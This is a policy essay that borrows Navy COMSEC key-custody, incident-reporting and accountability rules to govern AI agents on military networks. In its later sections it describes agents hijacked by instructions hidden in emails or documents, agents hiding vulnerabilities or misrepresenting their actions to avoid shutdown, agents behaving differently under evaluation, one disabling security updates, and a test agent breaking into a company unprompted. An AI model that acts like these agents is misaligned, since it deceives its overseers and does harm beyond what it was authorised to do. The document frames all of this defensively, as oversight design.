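An agent shouldn't be the only author of a report about itself. If hidden instructions in a document have misled it, its explanation may be wrong too. Logs from the systems it used are better evidence, and a person should check any summary that an AI writes from them.

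Suppose that at 14:00 monitoring software finds 43 valid requests from a brigade's spare-parts agent but only 40 signatures in its hardware's log. The software saves the logs, revokes the credential and sends a short first report to an outside office. By 10:00 the next day, a security specialist has found that a network fault made the agent's software send three requests twice. The specialist explains this in a second report, and the outside office records "no compromise". The brigade has lost its agent for most of a day. If someone had copied the key, the thief would have lost access within a minute or so of the alarm.

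### Events that should trigger a report without proof of harm

The Navy's list of incidents suggests several events that should require a report even if nobody can show that an attacker gained anything:

- **A working secret appears where it doesn't belong**, such as in the model's text, an ordinary log or an outside website. This is like finding a key outside its safe.
- **Two computers use a credential that belongs to one**, or the signature counts don't match. The Navy's nearest equivalent is one modern key in two devices.
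- **Someone gives a login to an unapproved agent**, including a personal one.
- **A retired credential still works.** The Navy treats a key as an incident if someone finds it after signing for its destruction.
- **Someone extends a credential's lifetime or permissions without approval**, or skips a required second approval.
- **An agent follows instructions hidden in a document or website**, even if the action it takes is harmless.
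- **Logs are missing**, or nobody has reviewed them on schedule.

Most of these events need no judgment about motive or damage, and software could detect several of them. In the Accenture case, the first event would have been the contractor giving the login to a personal agent. Software might have detected the login being used from an unfamiliar program, or passwords being sent to an unapproved site, long before two months had passed.

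Some events belong in a local record, as the Navy's lesser lapses do. If a service refuses an expired token or an agent ignores a malicious instruction, the controls have worked. The local office could still send monthly totals to the central one, because if a hundred units each blocked the same malicious document, they would probably want to know that others had too.

The first leak of a token should trigger a report, even if the token expires in ten minutes and might seem to fall under the Navy's exception for keys due for replacement within 48 hours. A leak often points to a fault that will leak the next token too, and the effects of anything a thief did with the first may last after it expires. Until someone fixes the fault, further leaks from the same source could be added to that report as a running count.

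Too many reports would make the system useless, because the outside office would stop reading them properly. GenAI.mil had nearly 26,000 agent sessions a day in the spring of 2026. If one session in 1,000 led to a report, and each report took two hours to evaluate, the office would need about seven people working eight-hour days. At one session in 100, it would need 65. Both rates are guesses, so a pilot should measure the actual rate before anyone finalizes the list of events that trigger a report.

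Reporting deadlines for agent credentials could follow the Navy's, but software would first revoke the credential and send an initial notice within minutes. A person would then report within 24 hours if the credential still worked when the problem was discovered, or if someone had copied it deliberately. For an expired credential, 48 hours might be enough, provided the logs are kept that long. Less serious cases could have 72 hours.

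Immediate revocation won't always be possible. For example, an agent that controls a ship's damage alarms may be too important to stop, and the ship may have no replacement. The ship's commander could then allow the equivalent of precautionary use, cutting the agent's permissions to the minimum, assigning a person to check its actions, and setting a fixed time to review the decision.

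## Is an AI agent more like a cleared custodian or a piece of keyed equipment?

An AI agent is closer to keyed equipment, because nobody can investigate it, punish it or hold it to a signature as the Navy does with the people who look after keys. But a cipher device does one job the same way every time, while an agent chooses how to do its job and can be talked into doing something else. The equipment rules are therefore useful for deciding who should answer for an agent, but much less useful for deciding how far to trust it. No official source seems to compare agents with either custodians or keyed equipment, so applying these rules to agents is an inference.

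### How someone becomes a custodian

A Navy account manager, formerly called the custodian, must be a US citizen and a permanent government employee, cleared for the most highly classified material the account may hold. Under *EKMS-1E*, an enlisted manager must have reached grade E-6 (petty officer first class) or been selected for it. Civilians need a similar grade, and both civilians and commissioned officers normally need six months' service. Anyone the Navy has removed from COMSEC duties for poor performance is ineligible. Managers take a Navy course before their appointment or, if no place is available, within 90 days of it.

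The commanding officer appoints the manager by letter, and no subordinate may sign it on the commander's behalf. A new commander has 60 days to sign a new letter. Rank and clearance alone don't entitle anyone to see a key. Each person also needs the commander's written permission and a reason connected with their duties.

The checks continue after the appointment. The commander must have a way of noticing and reporting significant changes in the lifestyle or finances of anyone with access, such as a sailor suddenly having a lot of money. At least once a quarter, the commander must also inspect the places where the unit keeps and uses keys, and may delegate only two of the four inspections.

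People sign the Department of Defense's *Cryptographic Access Certification and Termination* (2000) before they get access to classified cryptographic information, acknowledging that they may have to take a polygraph test and could be prosecuted for wilfully disclosing what they learn. Their duty of secrecy continues after their access ends. Section 793 of the federal criminal code, one of the laws listed on the form, also covers the loss of defence information through gross negligence. The Code of Federal Regulations (2022) sets similar conditions for contractors' employees, who may use keys but can't manage a Navy account.

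The *COMSEC Access Briefing* (2021), which the Pentagon's security agency, DCSA, gives to people about to receive access, describes the account manager as "personally responsible and accountable" for everything charged to the account. The government trusts managers partly because of their records and partly because they have careers and liberty to lose. That trust can still be misplaced, as it was when Jerry Whitworth sold the keys in his care.

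### How equipment holds a key

The military calls many of its cipher devices controlled cryptographic items. DSCA, the Pentagon agency that manages arms sales to allies, describes them as NSA-approved devices that contain cipher logic but need other equipment to do the whole job. An unkeyed device is unclassified, and its user doesn't need a clearance, but the central office of record still tracks it by serial number or quantity.

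A device takes on the classification of the key loaded into it, so people must handle a device holding a Secret key as Secret. Many newer models need an ignition key or a PIN. Once the user has removed the ignition key and stored it separately, people can usually handle the device as unclassified again. Units may ship a device with a key inside only if they can't remove the key.

A person is always accountable for the device. The account manager is responsible for it while it belongs to the account, and whoever takes it away signs for it. In places where non-US citizens have access, the Navy requires a US government employee to be responsible for each keyed device and someone to check at least monthly that it is still there.

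An older glossary by CNSS, the committee that sets policy for national security systems, defines accountability similarly. A person is entrusted with equipment, keys or information and is "answerable to proper authority" for their loss or misuse. A radio that holds a key isn't accountable in this sense, because it can't answer to an authority for the key's loss or misuse.

### Could an agent be a custodian?

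Investigators look into a person's past because it helps them predict, to some extent, how that person will behave. An agent's nearest equivalent is its test record, which is a weaker guide. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors warn that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation.

An AI agent's test results can also be uneven in ways that a person's rarely are. *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026) cites tests in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts but failed twice at a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. A commander who knew a sailor could do a hard job would reasonably assume the sailor could do an easier one.

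Punishment doesn't work either, because an agent has no pay, rank or freedom to lose. Its owner can shut it down, but threatening to do so might make matters worse. The allied agencies warn that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid a shutdown, or conceal a vulnerability it has found. COMSEC depends on people reporting their own mistakes, so a custodian that deceived or concealed in this way would be dangerous.

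An agent can also change what it does because of something it reads. In one of the agencies' examples, an attacker puts instructions in a phishing email, and an agent monitoring the inbox downloads malware. People fall for phishing too, but a custodian knows the difference between an order from the commander and a letter from a stranger. A language model receives both as text and may confuse them. The agencies recommend ranking instructions by source and filtering out malicious ones, but expect such controls to reduce the risk only partially.

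If 1,000 custodians received the same fraudulent letter, some would probably report it, but a message that fools one AI agent may fool 1,000 copies of it. Using different models may not help much, since Kim, Garg and colleagues found in 2025 that models often make the same mistakes.

The agencies' cases are invented, so they show how someone could manipulate an agent, but not how often it happens. Anthropic tested its automated reviewer on real cases in which agents had exceeded what their users authorised, and the Accenture contractor's agent apparently sent Pentagon logins to an outside website. Neither shows how often such incidents happen with agents on military networks.

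Copying causes a different problem because a commander's letter appoints one person, while a copy of an agent has the same instructions and memory as the original, including any secrets stored there. The letter would apply equally to both. The "digital birth certificate" that intelligence officials want might distinguish the two, but it wouldn't make either accountable.

### Could an agent be equipment?

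An agent without credentials is rather like a radio without a key. The agent can draft a message, but it can't open the brigade's parts database. Once it holds a credential for secret data, the computer it runs on must be protected at the secret level. The owner can withdraw the credential when the agent isn't working, much as an operator removes an ignition key.

Removing the key from a radio usually leaves nothing secret inside, but an AI agent that has searched secret records may have copied parts of them into its memory or notes. Withdrawing the agent's credential doesn't declassify those copies, so its owner would have to erase them or keep protecting them.

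Under a Navy rule, before a unit moves a device from a place where foreign nationals might have tampered with it to a more sensitive one, the unit needs permission and a qualified technician must examine the device. A unit that built an agent on an unclassified network could follow the same rule before installing it on a secret one. The agent would be harder to examine, though, than a circuit board, which a technician can compare with the approved design. Software can confirm that an agent's code is unmodified, but this wouldn't reveal that someone had corrupted the model's training data before the agent was approved.

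NSA approval also gives less assurance about a device that behaves inconsistently. If the NSA tests one radio thoroughly, it can expect the next thousand of the same design to work the same way. But the allied agencies point out that an agent may act differently even when given identical instructions.

An agent can also choose a harmful method when nobody has manipulated it. The agencies give the example of an agent that has to keep a system running as long as possible and disables security updates because they require a restart. Nextgov/FCW's *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* (2026) reports that an OpenAI test agent broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, although nobody had told it to attack the company. A faulty radio may fail to encrypt a message, but it won't look for another way to achieve its operator's aims.

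It therefore makes sense to record an agent as equipment but set its permissions as if it were an insider whom an enemy might recruit. The agencies similarly warn that an attacker can exploit a compromised agent "as an insider threat".

### Charging the agent to a named person

If an agent can't answer for its actions, someone else has to. Nichols dislikes the idea of agents as tools and wants officers to command them as subordinates, but assigns responsibility the same way the equipment rules do. Nichols argues that a person ordered into a position becomes answerable, but an agent doesn't, so the commander must own every authority and risk. Nichols developed these views partly by running dozens of agents on home computers as a hobby, which is useful experience but quite different from running them on a secret network.

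Having a named person for each agent is also useful in practice. Monitoring software can alert that person, investigators can call them, and the agent is less likely to keep running for months after everyone has forgotten why it exists.

The main difficulty is that many people influence what an agent does. One company trains the model, someone else writes the instructions, a sponsor vouches for the agent's identity, and a user gives it work. In another of the agencies' examples, several agents each handle part of a payment and the result is wrong, but nobody can tell which agent caused the error. If three officers had each signed for one of those agents, each could honestly say that their own agent had worked as approved.

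Making one officer responsible for the entire payment process would avoid this. The Navy does much the same with an account manager, who is responsible for the whole account even when dozens of users have signed for parts of it.

The arrangement could still be unfair if the officer had no real control, because the signature might then do little more than give the organisation someone to blame. Microsoft's digital escorts were in roughly this position, since they had to supervise commands that many of them didn't understand.

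### What could that person actually supervise?

Suppose a supply officer signs for ten agents, and each takes 1,000 actions a day. Reading all 10,000 actions at 30 seconds each would take about 83 hours. In one hour a day, the officer could check 120 of them, or 1.2%. If *n* of the day's actions are harmful, the chance that a random check includes at least one is about

1 − (1 − 0.012)ⁿ.

The chance that spot checks catch at least one harmful action is 1.2% if there is only one, 11% if there are ten and 70% if there are a hundred. These figures are based on an invented workload, but they illustrate why spot checks are much better at finding repeated faults than isolated ones. The Navy's quarterly inspections have the same weakness. Inspectors might well discover that a crew often leaves its safe unlocked, but they would probably miss a sailor who photographed one key.

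| What the agent's owner needs to control | Could one person do it? |
|---|---|
| The agent's purpose and permissions | Yes, by approving them and reviewing them regularly |
| Whether the unit still needs the agent | Yes; Navy managers already review their COMSEC holdings this way every year |
| Stopping the agent | Yes, if the owner has the authority and has practised |
| Unusual numbers of actions | Yes, if software sends an alert |
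| Repeated mistakes | Partly, by checking a sample |
| One harmful action | Rarely, unless the system holds it for approval |
| Helper agents | Only if the system reports them |

The number of agents matters too. An owner who spent half an hour a month reviewing each agent would need 25 hours a month for 50 agents and 100 hours for 200. The Navy requires that managing the account be the manager's primary duty, and it tells commanders to consider the size of the account when appointing a manager. Someone who signs for 200 agents on top of a full-time job is unlikely to supervise any of them properly.

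It would be reasonable to hold owners responsible for what they can control. An owner who ignored three alerts, or let the agent keep a permission they knew it didn't need, would deserve blame, but one who missed a single bad action among 10,000 probably wouldn't.

The espionage laws would rarely apply to honest mistakes of this kind. A more likely penalty would be a poor performance report or the loss of the appointment. The Navy requires comments on account managers' work in their performance reports.

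### A rightful holder can still misuse a credential

Critics of the comparison could object that custody rules mainly keep secrets from the wrong people. An agent may hold its own credential in secure hardware, with an accurate registry entry, and still delete the wrong files.

COMSEC has some rules about use. An authorised operator who transmits with an expired key has caused an incident, even if nobody stole anything. These rules are fairly easy to write because a key has few legitimate uses. But an agent with permission to change stock records could use it well or badly in thousands of ways, and no manual could list them all.

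Two people interviewed by Nextgov/FCW recommended limiting agents with controls outside the agent itself. A former federal chief information officer compared the problem to telling a dog to hunt in the yard, and advised closing the back gate first. Duncan Greatwood, who runs the security company Xage, said agents can bypass instructions, so separate controls should prevent them from reaching systems or changing data without authorisation.

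Custody can't replace limits on what an agent can do, but it can support them by recording who approved them and who must respond when the agent reaches one. An unregistered agent that can only read a parts table is probably less dangerous than a carefully registered one that can open the firewall. A unit with time to fix only one problem should usually reduce the agent's permissions.

### Heavy procedure encourages shortcuts

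A second objection is that people avoid slow procedures. If officers have to wait five days for an agent's credential but can lend the agent their own login in a minute, some will lend the login. The unit's registry would then list the approved agents but not the ones using borrowed logins.

In the allied agencies' hypothetical example, a procurement agent has excessive permissions because the organisation wanted to "reduce friction". The Department of War has also found its paperwork too slow. Its *DoW ICAM Workflow Implementation Guide* (2026) is replacing a form for requesting access to computer systems, and attributes unnecessary delays and poor data to manual data entry and sequential approvals.

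Its solution is to automate low-risk requests and ask a human only when a decision needs one. That would suit many agents, but the Department of War lists "non-human identities" among the examples of moderate to high-risk access. An agent that reads one harmless table might therefore wait as long for access as one that can change a financial system. Sorting agents by what they can do would be better than putting them all in the slower group.

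COMSEC rules are more flexible than their reputation suggests. If a key is about to expire during a conversation, a commanding officer can extend its use by up to two hours without asking the controlling authority or reporting the extension. Longer extensions need approval. Commands can also apply for waivers of many appointment rules, but a waiver lasts no more than a year and doesn't renew automatically.

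These exceptions probably prevent some violations, because a crew with a permitted way to finish an urgent call has less reason to break the rules. An agent could similarly get one short extension to complete a task, with no added permissions. The extension should be automatic and logged. Most importantly, getting an ordinary agent credential should take less effort than lending a login, and systems should make lending difficult. Otherwise, stricter rules could lead people to lend logins, making the network less safe.

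### Identity management already does much of this

The third objection is that the department doesn't need COMSEC as a model for registries, expiry dates or revocation. Ordinary identity management has all of these, and the department is already extending them. Under the August 2026 guide, applications and services, like people, have identities that someone must manage from beginning to end. When a person leaves, the system must disable their account within 24 hours of receiving notice. Each resource has an owner, and the software must log every request, approval and change. The department plans to complete the work by the end of September 2027.

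This objection is mostly right. An engineer who had never heard of COMSEC could design a good registry of agents, and it would suit software better than one based on paper receipts. COMSEC mainly adds outside record-keeping, personal liability and compulsory reporting, and these have some equivalents elsewhere. Defence contractors, for example, already have rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents.

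But the additions matter most when someone inside the organisation has made a mistake or has something to hide. An administrator might delete an unauthorised agent from the local registry, for example, but couldn't delete it from an outside office's list. An outside judge also has less reason than the company involved to dismiss an incident as trivial.

Personal liability is the hardest of the three to transfer. If owners have too little of it, putting their name to an agent is a formality, but too much could discourage them from signing for agents or reporting mistakes. Owners would therefore need the assurance the Navy gives its sailors that an honest report won't normally lead to punishment.

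The objection also leaves out the checks made before anyone issues a key. Investigators examine the custodian, and the NSA approves the device. Identity management can confirm which agent is asking for access, but not whether the agent is fit to have it. COMSEC has no ready-made test for fitness either. The allied agencies say gaps in current evaluation methods can make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably.
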